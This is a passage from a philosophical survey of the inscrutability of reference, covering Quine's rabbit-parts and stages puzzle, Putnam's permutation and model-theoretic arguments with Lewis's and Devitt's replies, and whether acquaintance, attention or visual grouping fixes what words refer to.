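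Wright's proposal shows that the parts interpretation can survive Evans's argument, but it does not remove Evans's complaint about simplicity. That complaint will matter little to Quine but a good deal to anyone who thinks simplicity helps make an interpretation correct.

Evans also argued that interpreting nouns as applying to stages cannot account for the past tense. "A rabbit was running" can be true even if the rabbit died in mid-stride and so has no later stage that could have been running. Wright and Richard answered that the sentence has two readings. It can mean that some present rabbit was running earlier, which requires a later stage. It can also mean that at some past time there was a rabbit running, which requires only the past stage. Williams accepts their answer but adds a harder example, "John read *War and Peace* yesterday", which may be true of the day without being true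 of any moment in it. He therefore lets verbs apply to stages relative to stretches of time, but does not change how nouns such as "rabbit" apply.

### Rabbits and ears

Jerry Fodor took up the problem in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) because it threatened his theory of mind. On a purely informational theory, a mental symbol means whatever it carries information about, and anything that carries information about rabbits also carries information about their undetached parts. According to *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem* (1997), Fodor tried to distinguish the two contents by the inferences a thinker is disposed to make.

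His test uses one word for a thing and another for a part of it. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, and speakers who understand the words will not accept "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" of anything. Suppose that "rabbit" applies to the undetached parts of rabbits, and "ear" to the undetached parts of ears. Then both words apply to the tip of a rabbit's ear, and also to the ear itself if a thing counts as one of its own parts. Williams sees no way to interpret "ear" that avoids this overlap, since a rabbit's ears are among its parts.

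The sentence contains no word for "same", so the defender of parts might try reinterpreting "and" instead. In a review of Fodor's book, John Lee asked how a radical translator could know that a word means "and" before settling what the nouns apply to. Abbott (1995), in *Comments*, replied that Quine thought the logical connectives could be translated. This reply helps Fodor only when "and" links whole sentences. A speaker who tugs a black rabbit's white ear may well accept "This is an ear" and "This is a rabbit", and still reject "This is both an ear and a rabbit". The test therefore needs a "this" that refers to the same object in both halves of the sentence. Such expressions belong to the apparatus of individuation, which Quine thinks we can retranslate. He would still have to show how to do it here without disrupting the translation of other sentences.

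*Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem* uses three counterexamples to argue that the test fails. Wakefield (2003), in *Fodor on Inscrutability*, thinks that the proposal survives those objections but fails for other reasons. One is that Fodor has no right to assume that all the predicates of a language apply to the same sort of entity. Without that assumption, "rabbit" could apply to the lasting undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to momentary stages of ears. Nothing is both lasting and momentary, so "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be false, as it should be.

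Mixing entities is not enough to disqualify this interpretation, even if it looks contrived, because Williams also mixes them when he takes "rabbit" to apply to whole rabbits. He treats a rabbit as extended through time, so "rabbit" applies to the animal's entire history. "Is running" applies to momentary stages, and a rabbit is running now if its present stage is one of them. The mixture of parts and stages would still need many further adjustments to fit everything speakers say about rabbits and their ears.

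Williams considers another reply, on which nouns depend on context just as "white" does. A tiny part counts as a rabbit if it and the parts that belong with it in the context make up a rabbit. In a conversation about ears, it and those parts make up only an ear, so it does not count as a rabbit. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" would then be true only if the context changed partway through the sentence. But Williams relies on such a change elsewhere, to allow that something is both a 35-year-old statue and a million-year-old lump of clay. He cannot say why "rabbit" and "ear" should not produce the same change, and he regards the sentence as a serious problem for the parts interpretation.

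Stages do not face this problem. A stage of an ear is only part of a stage of a rabbit, so no stage is both. A stage of a statue can also be a stage of a lump of clay, but there is nothing wrong with calling something both a statue and a lump of clay. Williams concludes that interpretations in terms of whole histories and of stages fit the same patterns of assent and dissent in all but far-fetched cases, while the interpretation in terms of parts goes wrong in some ordinary ones. Excluding stages would require new sentences or a further constraint such as simplicity.

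This weakens the usual example for phenomenal intentionality. Graham, Horgan and Tienson rely mainly on undetached parts, the rivals that ordinary patterns of speech do most to exclude. Their case that fixing reference requires experience would be stronger if they relied on stages.

### Why permutations pass every test

The same tests cannot rule out a permutation. For any permutation π, *a* is the same object as *b* exactly when π(*a*) is the same object as π(*b*), so "is the same as" can keep its ordinary meaning and need not be replaced with "belongs with". A permutation also preserves number, because a one-to-one mapping takes two objects to two objects. In the earlier example with Flopsy, Rover and Paris, the permuted word "rabbit" applied only to Paris, so the answer to "How many rabbits are there?" was still "One".

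Evans's and Fodor's tests give the same result. The mapping sends the objects that belong to both of two sets to exactly the objects that belong to both of the new sets. "White rabbit" therefore applies to the substitutes for white rabbits and to nothing else, even if a brown rabbit has a white foot. Likewise, if nothing was both a rabbit and an ear, nothing belongs to both of the new sets.

No permutation produces the interpretation on which "rabbit" applies to every undetached part of a rabbit, because a one-to-one mapping can't take one rabbit to its many parts. This is why counting could provide evidence against that interpretation. But a permutation can still replace the whole with a part. Let π swap every rabbit with its own head and leave everything else unchanged. "Rabbit" now applies to rabbits' heads, and "head" applies to rabbits and to the heads of other animals. A speaker who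 sees one rabbit and says "one" is right, since there is one rabbit's head. Nothing is both a rabbit and a head, and "white rabbit" applies to the head of any white rabbit.

The causal rule that seemed to exclude Paris also does much less to exclude rabbits' heads, because people who see a rabbit usually see its head too.

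## Putnam's model-theoretic argument and the "just more theory" reply

Permutations pass every test of identity and counting because of a general theorem. If we use a permutation to reassign names and predicates together, every sentence keeps its truth value. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) traces arguments of this kind back at least to Gottlob Frege in 1893. Button pictures all the objects in the world laid out with labels, some for single objects and some for collections, and then someone shuffles the objects but leaves the labels where they were.

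### Proof of the permutation theorem

In the permuted interpretation, a name that referred to *a* refers to π(*a*). A predicate that was true of *a* is now true of π(*a*). A relational predicate that was true of *a* and *b*, in that order, is now true of π(*a*) and π(*b*). The predicates are true of nothing else. We can then show that any phrase that was true of certain objects is now true of their images, the objects to which π sends them, and that any phrase that was false of them is now false of their images. The proof starts with the shortest phrases and builds up:

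1. **Predicates.** "*x* is smaller than *y*" is true of π(*a*) and π(*b*) if it was true of *a* and *b*, because we defined it that way. Otherwise it is false of them, since π is one-to-one and no other pair of objects has π(*a*) and π(*b*) as its images.
2. **Identity.** As with the counting tests, π(*a*) and π(*b*) are the same object exactly when *a* and *b* are.
3. **"Not" and "and".** Whether "not P" is true depends only on whether P is true, and "P and Q" depends only on P and Q. If the parts keep their truth values, so does the whole.
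4. **"Every" and "some".** "Everything is F" was true if "is F" was true of every object *a*. By the earlier steps, that is so exactly when "is F" is now true of π(*a*) for every *a*. Since π leaves no object out, these images make up the whole domain, and "Everything is F" keeps its truth value. "Something is F" needs no separate step, because it means that not everything is not F.

The earlier example, in which π sends Flopsy to Paris, Paris to Rover, and Rover to Flopsy, did not include a relation. The relational predicate "is smaller than" changes as follows:

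| "Is smaller than" was true of | It is now true of |
|---|---|
| Flopsy and Rover | Paris and Flopsy |
| Flopsy and Paris | Paris and Rover |
| Rover and Paris | Flopsy and Rover |

"Flopsy is smaller than Rover" is still true, because "Flopsy" now refers to Paris, "Rover" refers to Flopsy, and the first row of the table pairs Paris with Flopsy. "Something is smaller than everything else" is also still true, but now because of Paris rather than Flopsy.

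Expressions for identity and number keep their ordinary meaning, so Sher concludes in *The model-theoretic argument* that the theorem threatens at most the other words of a language. This doesn't help with "rabbit", since a permutation can map rabbits to other objects.

### Cats, mats and cherries

Someone might reply that a good interpretation should also get the truth values right in circumstances that have not arisen. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam constructed an example to meet this demand. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that what they stand for varies from one possible world to another:

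| Circumstances | "Cat" stands for | "Mat" stands for | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False |

The sentence is false in the last row because no cherry is ever on a quark. It therefore has the same truth value under both interpretations in every possible world. But the actual world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so "cat" refers to cherries under the new interpretation.

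To extend the example from a single sentence to a whole language, we can choose a permutation for each possible world and apply the theorem in each world separately. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, note that Putnam proved formally that such reinterpretations are always available. They take the problem to be that a sentence's truth conditions do not fix what its words denote. Ordinary paraphrases are a harmless case of this. "The woman sold a car to the man" is true in the same circumstances as "The man bought a car from the woman", although "sold" and "bought" stand for different relations. Other English sentences distinguish selling from buying, but no sentence distinguishes a permuted interpretation from the original.

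Putnam anticipated the objection that the new meaning of "cat" is unnatural because whether something counts as a "cat" depends on what cherries are doing elsewhere. He answered that which meanings seem unnatural depends on which words we take as basic. If speakers took the new meanings of "cat", "mat", "cherry" and "tree" as basic, they would have to define our meanings by cases, and ours would look like the unnatural ones. This answer shows that definitions alone do not favour cats as what "cat" refers to, but it leaves open whether something outside language does, such as a real similarity among cats.

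### What the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem adds

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, began from a different result, the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. It concerns theories in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over objects but not over their properties. If such a theory has a countable vocabulary and is true under some interpretation, it is also true under one with a countable domain. A set is countable if we can list all its members, even if the list is endless. The whole numbers are countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, are not.

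Cantor's result that the real numbers are uncountable is a theorem of set theory, yet by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, set theory is true under an interpretation that has only countably many objects. These facts are consistent. "The real numbers are uncountable" means that no pairing matches the real numbers one-to-one with the whole numbers. Under the countable interpretation, "no pairing" covers only the pairings in the domain, and the pairing that would match them lies outside it.

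A permutation leaves the domain unchanged, but the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem shows that a theory may not even settle how many things it is about. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the sentence that every set can be built up by a certain step-by-step procedure. Putnam proved that an interpretation can make this sentence true while giving the correct value to everything that anyone could measure. So if only our axioms and measurements determine which interpretation is correct, the sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false, unless we adopt a further axiom that decides it.

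Putnam's model-theoretic argument doesn't make the problem about "rabbit" any worse than the permutation theorem already does. Its main target was metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could devise, might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that a consistent theory is true under some interpretation, and if the theory says the world is infinite, we can choose an interpretation with as many objects as the world has. Matching those objects one-to-one with the things in the world then makes the theory true of the world. Lewis (1984) remarks in *Putnam's Paradox* that this needs no deep mathematics, since almost any world with enough things in it can be made to fit almost any consistent theory.

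Unlike Quine, Putnam did not accept that reference is inscrutable. He thought metaphysical realism implies that it is, and that realists should therefore give up their view. He proposed instead that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences. On this account, we can dismiss an interpretation that assigns dogs to "cat" just by saying that we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. He did not think a metaphysical realist could give this reply, because the realist would first have to explain how the words "cat", "dogs" and "refer" in it got their referents.

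### Any constraint is "just more theory"

A natural response is to add a constraint on reference, such as the causal rule that seemed to exclude Paris. Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs is "just adding more theory", because the words of that theory are as open to reinterpretation as any others.

Suppose we add the sentence "'Flopsy' refers to what causes people to say 'Flopsy'". A permutation that swaps the rabbit with Paris, but leaves people and their utterances alone, makes the name refer to Paris. It also changes what "causes" means, so that the word is true of Paris and an utterance whenever the rabbit causes that utterance. The added sentence is still true, because Paris "causes" people to say "Flopsy" in this new sense. Putnam thought this would always happen unless "metaphysical glue" already attached "causes" to one particular relation.

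Lewis traced the difficulty to an assumption about how words get their referents. A detective might introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name then refers to the murderer, if there is one, because the words in the detective's description already refer to things. Lewis called the attempt to explain all reference in this way global descriptivism. It treats the whole vocabulary as new and counts any interpretation that makes our total theory true as correct. The permutation theorem then implies that too many interpretations are correct, since there are no older words whose referents could narrow them down.

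### Meeting a constraint and believing it

According to Lewis, who credited Michael Devitt with making the point before him, Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. A causal constraint requires that a name's referent really cause people to use the name, not merely that the sentence "The referent causes people to use the name" come out true under some interpretation. Paris does not cause people to say "Flopsy", so the permuted interpretation breaks the constraint, however it reinterprets the word "causes". Similarly, an engineer who redefined "strong enough" could make the sentence "The bridge's cables are strong enough" true without making the bridge any safer.

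Lewis thought that Putnam's reply seems to work partly because of the conventions of debate. A sceptic asks how determinate reference is possible, and a philosopher describes a constraint. The sceptic then asks how the words of that description refer. If the philosopher repeats the description, she seems to be begging the question, and if she offers another, the sceptic can challenge that one too. She will never win the debate, but her first answer may still have been correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint it describes.

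Lewis found a better motive for the reply in Putnam's remark that "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If theories of reference were true only because speakers had decided how their words should work, each constraint would indeed be one more thing that speakers say or think. But Lewis concluded that reference is not entirely up to us. He was certain that some constraint holds because he found Putnam's result incredible, and he was prepared to say so before identifying it.

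Sher also objects that a theory of reference is already interpreted, because theorists state it in words such as "cause", which they have taken from other theories and already understand. They may later examine how "cause" got its own reference while holding other words fixed. This seems a fair description of how inquiry proceeds, but Putnam could ask what gives all the words their referents at once, and revising our theories one at a time does not answer that.

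Putnam's defenders reply that he never expected merely accepting the sentences of a causal theory to fix reference. On their reading, he derives an absurd result from the realist's assumptions, and the realist can escape it only with an informative and plausible account of reference. The central issue is then which relation constrains reference. In the example above, the rabbit causes people to say "Flopsy", and Paris stands in a different relation to their saying it, which we can call causation*. The name refers to the rabbit if reference has to conform to causation, and to the city if it has to conform to causation*. Both relations exist, so a defender of Putnam can ask why reference should have to conform to causation rather than causation*.

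Lewis answered that some relations and kinds mark real divisions in nature and so are better suited to be referred to. A realist could also decline to explain why reference is one relation and not another. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and nobody expects them to explain why water isn't something else. But the comparison assumes that "reference", like "water", already picks out one thing, which is what the sceptic doubts. Putnam seems not to have ruled out that some constraint fixes reference, and neither Lewis nor Devitt seems to have shown which one does.

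Button pursues an argument that he names after Igor Douven and Putnam. Some realists believe that an ideal theory might be false about almost everything. That theory would include a theory of reference, so these realists should admit that their theory of reference could be false too. They would then have to take seriously the possibility that their words do not refer to anything in particular. Button considers this incoherent, and it is at least very odd, because nobody could state the worry in words that did not refer. A realist can avoid the argument by denying that our theories could be wrong about almost everything.

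### Can we reinterpret "what appears to me like this"?

Putnam also applied his argument to experience, in three steps. Experience might seem to fix reference better than causation does, because if I have a vivid experience of red and think "this", no one has to tell me which experience I mean. In the first step, Putnam supposed that our ideal theory must correctly predict all our sensations (our "sense data"). Terms for material objects, such as "cat" and "dog", would still refer to different things under different interpretations that satisfied this requirement.

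Putnam's second step concerns past experiences. Suppose I attend to a sensation and decide that "red" will mean "whatever is like this". Putnam agreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein that this does not settle which relation of likeness I have in mind, because the likeness between today's sensation and yesterday's is not present to my mind. If only my total theory selects the relation, then terms for my past sensations are open to reinterpretation too. The third step extends this to present sensations. It adds the assumption, also from Wittgenstein, that it makes no sense to speak of truth in a private language that lasts for a single moment.

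Only the first step follows from the theorem about interpretations. The others depend on claims about attention and private language that many philosophers reject. Someone who thinks experience fixes the reference of some words can therefore accept the theorem and reject Putnam's second or third step.

Wolfgang Schwarz considers such a position in a 2004 blog post, *The Acquaintance Reply to Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument*. He asks what materialists should say about the phrase "the distinctive quality of my current red-experience" if they hold that the quality is a property of brain states, but that no amount of physical information would tell us how it appears to the person who has it. They might say that the phrase refers to whatever appears to me in this distinctive way. How things appear to us would also help settle what ordinary words refer to. "Red", for example, would refer to what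 normally appears to us the way red things do.

But the phrase "appears to me in such-and-such a way" also needs interpreting. If patterns of use or causal chains determine its meaning, someone could find a physical condition that fits the patterns and claim that we had meant this condition all along. Physical information would then reveal what satisfied it, contrary to what these materialists believe. They also can't say that the correct interpretation is the one that *appears* correct to me, since "appears" would need interpreting again, which leads to a regress. Schwarz infers that the reply requires some words for experience to refer directly, through acquaintance. A thinker is acquainted with an experience, in this sense, if she is aware of it without having to identify it by a description.

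If there are such words, global descriptivism, the starting point of Putnam's argument, is false. Schwarz thinks the position that there are such words is mistaken but admits that he needs another argument against it. His main worry is that nobody has explained how acquaintance gives a word its referent. A reader suggested that words for experiences are special because they stand for the same thing however the world turns out to be. Schwarz replied that the same is arguably true of "H₂O", so this feature would not explain how words for experiences get their meaning.

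The acquaintance reply works the same way as Lewis and Devitt's answer. Suppose a woman has a headache and an itch, and a permutation swaps them. When she thinks "This throbs" about the headache, the permuted interpretation assigns the itch to "this" and makes "throbs" true of the itch, so her thought is true under both interpretations. If she objects that she is acquainted with the headache as the thing she means, a sceptic can reinterpret "is acquainted with" too. She can answer that the acquaintance itself fixes what she means, not the sentence about it, but then a causal theorist can say the same about causation.

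Lewis made this point about every supposed power of grasping things directly. He asked why reference to a cat should be more secure if we grip her with mental rays than if we hold her in our hands. The "just more theory" reply defeats either both causation and acquaintance or neither. So defenders of phenomenal intentionality cannot use it to show that the physical facts leave reference open and then exempt experience. The second premise of the determinacy argument, that the physical facts do not fix reference, needs other support.

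A defender of acquaintance could try to explain why experience is different by comparing it with quotation. The sentence "'Rabbit' has six letters" contains the word it is about, so it needs no causal chain to connect it with that word. Perhaps a thought about a present headache likewise contains the headache, which might be how the thought attaches to it directly. But containing a thing does not always settle what one means. The quotation could stand for the word "rabbit" in general or for one printed copy of it. In the same way, a thought that contained an experience of scarlet could be about that experience, about scarlet, or about red. This is close to Putnam's point about likeness, and it suggests that acquaintance is more likely to fix the reference of a word for one present experience than that of a general word such as "red".

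### Magical theories of reference

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam called a theory of reference magical if it says that some representations are necessarily connected with what they represent, as people once believed a person's true name was connected with that person. He argued that mental images, like pictures, have no such connection. In one of his examples, people on another planet have never seen or imagined a tree. A spaceship accidentally drops a sheet of paper on which spilled paint happens to form the outline of one. Someone who looks at the paper may have a mental image exactly like one of our images of a tree, but theirs does not represent a tree. Putnam also imagined a hypnotist making a person who knew no Japanese think in Japanese sentences, with a feeling of understanding them. That feeling would not give the sentences a meaning for that person.

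The tree example works against anyone who believes that an image refers to trees all by itself. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality who hold that the thinker's surroundings determine reference to natural kinds can agree that the image is not of a tree and add that it still represents something tall with branches. The hypnotised person is a harder problem for those who appeal to a special experience of understanding, because they have to say that a true feeling of understanding would differ from the one the hypnotist produced.

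In *Models and Reality*, Putnam accepted that direct grasping would fix reference. He wrote that if we have more than our theories and observations to fix an interpretation, "then the problem disappears". He objected that philosophers who rely on direct grasping never explain it. He asked what process in the brain could be the perception of a mathematical object, and why it would be the perception of one such object and not another. Button quotes William James on the folk belief that knowing a thing's name gives one power over it, and sees the same hope in philosophers who think they have solved a problem once they have named the solution. "Acquaintance" could easily become such a name, but acquaintance need not involve anything supernatural. Putnam regarded sensations as a proper subject for psychology, and awareness of one's own headache is much less mysterious than awareness of the number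 2.

### From experiences to rabbits

Suppose acquaintance succeeds. Let the domain contain Flopsy, Paris, and an experience, E, that a woman has when she looks at the rabbit. She is acquainted with E, so no correct interpretation may move it. A permutation that exchanges Flopsy and Paris satisfies this requirement:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
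| "E" | the experience | the experience |
| "is an experience" | the set containing E | the set containing E |
| "Flopsy" | Flopsy | Paris |
| "causes" | true of Flopsy and E | true of Paris and E |

She can describe Flopsy as the thing that causes E, but the description is true under both interpretations. The first two rows list what acquaintance has fixed, and the last two list what it has left open. It leaves open the reference of every word for an outer thing and every word for a relation between outer things and experiences.

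She might instead leave out "causes" and describe the world as containing things that stand in *some* relation to her experiences. Lewis notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated Putnam's argument in 1928, in an article on Bertrand Russell's causal theory of perception. Russell had held that we can learn the structure of the outer world from perception, but not what its parts are like in themselves. Newman observed that any large enough collection of things has a given structure under some relation. If we know only the world's structure, we therefore know little more than how many things it contains.

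To exclude Paris, something must attach the word "causes" to causation. A person might be acquainted with causation too, for example in feeling a push. That would make the reply much stronger, but she would need a separate argument to show that what she feels is the same relation that connects rabbits with visual experiences. Otherwise she can follow Lewis and Devitt and say that "Flopsy" refers to the rabbit because the rabbit does in fact cause E. Causation then connects the name to the rabbit, and E is only the end of the causal chain. A brain state or an utterance could end the chain equally well, whether or not it involved any experience.

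Putnam later turned the gap between experiences and outer objects into an objection to indirect realism, the view that we perceive outer objects only by being aware of something inner, such as sense data. Reynolds (2003), in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends this version of the argument. If everything available to the mind is inner, an interpretation that moves only outer objects leaves all of it unchanged. Reynolds thinks Putnam's earlier replies to causal theorists make more sense if the argument targets indirect realism. He also argues that causal theorists of reference should become direct realists, who believe that we perceive outer objects themselves. A direct realist would object to how the table treats E, because on that view seeing Flopsy is a relation to the rabbit, not an inner item merely caused by a rabbit.

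## Whether seeing an object rules out reinterpretation

When a person looks at a rabbit, she seems to see one whole animal. Matthen generalizes this in *Some Principles of Ephemeral Vision*: "Visual experience is normally structured around material objects". By "material objects" he means masses with continuous surfaces around them. He adds that the claim is contested, and that we also seem to see shadows and reflections, which have no mass. But people react differently to these than to material objects. In an example from *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing*, a driver brakes for a car that pulls into her lane but not for the shadow of a cloud.

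If vision presents bounded wholes that last through time, a thought based on vision might be about those wholes. Suppose a woman looks at Flopsy and thinks "That is white." Her thought is demonstrative, meaning it picks out its object as "this" or "that" rather than by a description. It would be about the rabbit, not a stage or part of it, because the rabbit is what she sees. The word "rabbit" could then apply to anything of the same kind as that object. This proposal does not require the special experience of thinking that Graham, Horgan and Tienson rely on.

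### Campbell on conscious attention

The best-known version comes from John Campbell's *Reference and Consciousness* (2002). He believes that we know what a demonstrative refers to by consciously attending to the thing, and that this knowledge justifies how we then use the word. Ávila Cañamares (2014), in *Atención, referencia e inescrutabilidad*, explains how Campbell used this view to argue against Quine.

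Campbell began with stimulus meaning, which Quine thought a linguist could describe before asking about reference. But stimulation alone does not make anyone assent. In inattentional blindness, an object affects a person's eyes in the normal way, but she fails to notice it because she is attending to something else. People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes. A speaker with a rabbit in full view may therefore neither accept nor reject "Gavagai", so an adequate description of the evidence has to mention attention.

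Campbell then argued that attention distinguishes candidate referents that pointing does not. Someone attending to a momentary stage of a rabbit will stop when the stage ends, whereas someone attending to the rabbit will carry on. Someone attending to one undetached part will notice blood only on that part, whereas someone attending to the whole animal will notice it in many places. If Campbell is right, the facts about reference that Quine could not find were available in ordinary perception.

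Ávila Cañamares thinks the point about stimulation weakens Quine's position only slightly. Quine later described how a pointing finger makes one region of a scene stand out, and he stopped treating stimulus meaning as the meaning of an observation sentence. The more serious problem is that Campbell left out the connection Quine drew between reference and quantification, the use of words such as "every" and "some" with their associated pronouns. In Quine's slogan, to be is to be the value of a variable. Speakers refer to whatever their "something" and "it" range over, and they can refer in this full sense only if they have mastered the apparatus of individuation.

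Quine allowed that people and other higher animals are born with a tendency to pick out bodies from their surroundings, which he called perceptual reification. But picking out a ball does not count as referring to it until one can ask whether it is the same ball as before or another just like it. Answering that question requires a theory of space, time and the paths that bodies follow when nobody is watching.

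According to Ávila Cañamares, attention and reference in this full sense can vary separately. Two observers may attend to the same place for the same length of time, one enjoying a succession of brief rabbit stages and the other a single persisting rabbit. Conversely, a person studying the movements of one leg and a person watching the whole animal attend differently but may agree entirely about what rabbits are. If we asked these people what they were attending to, a linguist could retranslate their answers like any others. Even if we discovered that speakers say "Gavagai" only when attending to a rabbit's head, the word could still apply to heads, to stages of heads or to undetached parts of heads.

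Campbell could reject Quine's account of what reference requires, and many philosophers would. The example of the two observers is harder for him to avoid because it needs no premise about quantification. His test for stages assumes that someone interested in stages attends to one and then stops. If she attends to each stage as it comes, she will look and respond exactly like someone attending to the rabbit. The test with blood is better because it distinguishes attending to one ear from attending to the animal, but it does not distinguish attending to the animal from attending to all its undetached parts together.

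### How vision groups parts into wholes

Attention has to have something to settle on. Campbell gives the example of a hand clasping a glass, where the parts of the glass are no closer to one another than they are to the fingers. Something must separate the glass from the hand before anyone can attend to either. White follows Campbell in assigning this work to the Gestalt principles, which Max Wertheimer and other psychologists used to describe how people see separate elements as belonging together:

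- People tend to group elements that are close together or look alike.
- They tend to see segments that lie along one smooth path as a single line.
- They tend to see a closed outline as the edge of a distinct thing, and to fill in small gaps in it.
- They tend to group elements that move in the same direction at the same speed.

Stephen Palmer and Irvin Rock added a principle they considered more basic, that people see a connected region with uniform visual features as one unit. This is why a black dot on white paper looks like a dot.

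A rabbit satisfies all of these. Its outline is continuous, its fur is fairly uniform, and its front and back halves move together. White proposes that grouping first divides the scene into regions, and that attention then selects one of the candidates within a region, such as the rabbit, its present stage or its parts. Grouping also makes attention more likely to select the lasting whole. This would explain why we rarely see a rabbit as an assembly of parts, and why someone staring at its nose still sees the nose of a rabbit.

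Some experiments support the idea that grouping marks out the units of attention. People who glance at a display sometimes combine features of different items, for example by reporting a red square after seeing a red circle and a green square. White cites William Prinzmetal's 1995 review of studies in which items were grouped by proximity, similarity or smooth continuation. People combined features of items in the same group more often than features of items in different groups.

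Tracking experiments show a similar preference for wholes. Several identical items move unpredictably about a screen, and observers try to keep track of a few targets that the experimenters marked at the start. In 2001, the psychologists Brian Scholl, Zenon Pylyshyn and Jacob Feldman joined each target to an item that observers were supposed to ignore, for example with a straight line, so that the target became one end of a larger figure. Observers tracked these ends much less well than they tracked separate items, though how much worse they did depended on how the items were joined.

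These results are evidence against the idea that people can attend to any part of an object as easily as to the whole, but they do little to rule out the other interpretations. An observer who picks out the right item at the end has tracked a lasting item, and has equally tracked a series of stages, each belonging with the one before. The results also fit the parts interpretation if it says that the observer tracked a group of parts that belong together, because tracking the group and tracking the whole require the same performance.

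The philosopher Ben Phillips argued in 2017 that there is no fact of the matter about whether the "objects" in such research are ordinary three-dimensional bodies or facing surfaces, the parts of bodies that reflect light into the viewer's eyes. When Flopsy sits sideways on, her facing surface is her flank, which has the same outline as she does. Closure and uniform texture therefore favour the flank as much as the rabbit.

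Phillips argued that when people see a ball as a ball and not as a hollow shell, the state involved could represent its object either as a sphere or as the facing surface of a sphere. These are different properties, and both assignments fit, so the experience does not show that the visual system represents more than the flank. Similarly, when people follow a body that passes behind a screen, their visual system may represent it as the same body as before, or it may represent the surface now in view as belonging to the same body as the surface in view a moment ago. This has the same form as replacing "is the same as" with "belongs with" in the counting tests. Phillips also doubted that successful action could settle the matter, since both schemes explain equally well how a person picks up the ball, and he thought appeals to natural selection would fail for the same reason.

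Phillips held that this argument would stand even if Quine was wrong about language. That seems right, because vision has fewer resources than language. A speaker can use words like "side" and "behind" to say that she means the animal and not its visible side. If her visual states have no comparable vocabulary, thought may have to supply some of the determinacy that it was supposed to inherit from perception.

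### Attention and the look of things

White wants to show that attention and grouping fix content *by* changing what experience is like. The most discussed evidence about attention comes from Carrasco, Ling and Read's *Attention alters appearance* (2004). Observers looked at a central point on a screen. A brief cue drew their attention to the left, right or centre, and then a striped patch appeared on each side of the point. Observers reported the orientation of the stripes in whichever patch looked higher in contrast. One patch always had the same contrast, and the other's varied from trial to trial. Carrasco and colleagues used the observers' choices to estimate the contrast at which the two patches looked equal. A patch that attracted attention looked equal to a neighbour whose contrast was actually higher.

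An early objection was that the cue might bias people's answers without changing how anything looked. *Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance* describes two controls in the original study. Attention drawn by a brief cue fades quickly, so the experimenters lengthened the delay between the cue and the patches, and the effect disappeared. They also asked observers to report the patch with the *lower* contrast, which would expose a simple tendency to choose the cued side.

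Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider were not persuaded. As White reports their 2017 paper, they think that attention makes a patch more salient without making its contrast look any higher. On their view, when two patches look equally strong and people have to choose one quickly, they choose the one that stands out. In support, they cite studies that asked people whether two patches looked the same in contrast, instead of which looked stronger, and found that attention made no difference to the answers.

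Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, told participants whether to report the higher or the lower contrast only after the patches had vanished, so they could not prepare an answer. At low contrast, a patch had an apparent contrast of 26.81 per cent with attention and 22 per cent without it. At high contrast the effect reversed, to 51.66 per cent with attention and 60 per cent without it. A habit of calling the more salient patch the stronger one would not produce that reversal. But *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli* found that the result can depend on how experimenters make the comparison. Attention changed the appearance of stimuli alternating 3.75 times a second when they were side by side, but had no detectable effect when they appeared one after the other in the same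 place.

White argues that attention helps to determine the content of experience, either by raising an object's apparent contrast, which changes the properties it seems to have, or by only making the object more salient, which changes which object the experience is about. But the experiments support only the claim about properties. The patches were in different places, so making one more salient selected it from its neighbour, not from its own stages or undetached parts. White extends the idea to rabbits by comparing them with the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. But seeing the duck and seeing the rabbit come with different judgements about where the beak or the ears are. Nobody has found a comparable difference between seeing a rabbit and seeing a succession of rabbit stages.

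### Whether the mechanism could do the work alone

Attention and grouping are also processes in the brain. White considers the objection that these processes fix what a perception represents, and that the accompanying change in experience is a side effect.

He replies in part that without experience we would have little reason to think that attention and grouping affect content at all. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out of them look like three whole discs partly covered by a white triangle. The triangle looks brighter than the page, although it reflects the same amount of light. We call this an illusion because the way the figure looks leads us to think that the experience represents a triangle that isn't there. This is a good reason to think that we learn what we perceive through experience. But a thermometer can be our only way to find out how hot a liquid is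 even though it doesn't heat the liquid, and experience might likewise reveal a content that the visual system has already fixed.

The other part of the reply deals with blindsight. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when made to guess, they can reliably tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Something in them seems to represent the line without any visual experience. White distinguishes personal-level content, which a person consciously perceives and can report, from sub-personal content, which belongs to stages of processing inside the visual system and can guide a guess. On this view, blindsight shows only that sub-personal content can occur without personal-level content.

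A critic can answer that conscious perception inherits the content that the sub-personal states already have. White denies that those states have any determinate content of their own. He argues that their causes and biological functions cannot determine which of several co-occurring things they represent, such as a line, its present stage or its undetached parts. He suggests that we say the blindsighted person's brain represents a *line* because the same states normally help to produce a conscious experience of one.

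This reply creates a problem for his account of grouping. White writes that the grouping principles are "not indeterminate between" rabbits, stages and parts. If the brain's grouping process, described in physical terms, favours whole rabbits, it settles the matter before experience comes in, and a causal or functional theory of content could use it. If the process favours whole rabbits only because it leads to an experience *of* whole rabbits, it does not explain how the experience came to be of them.

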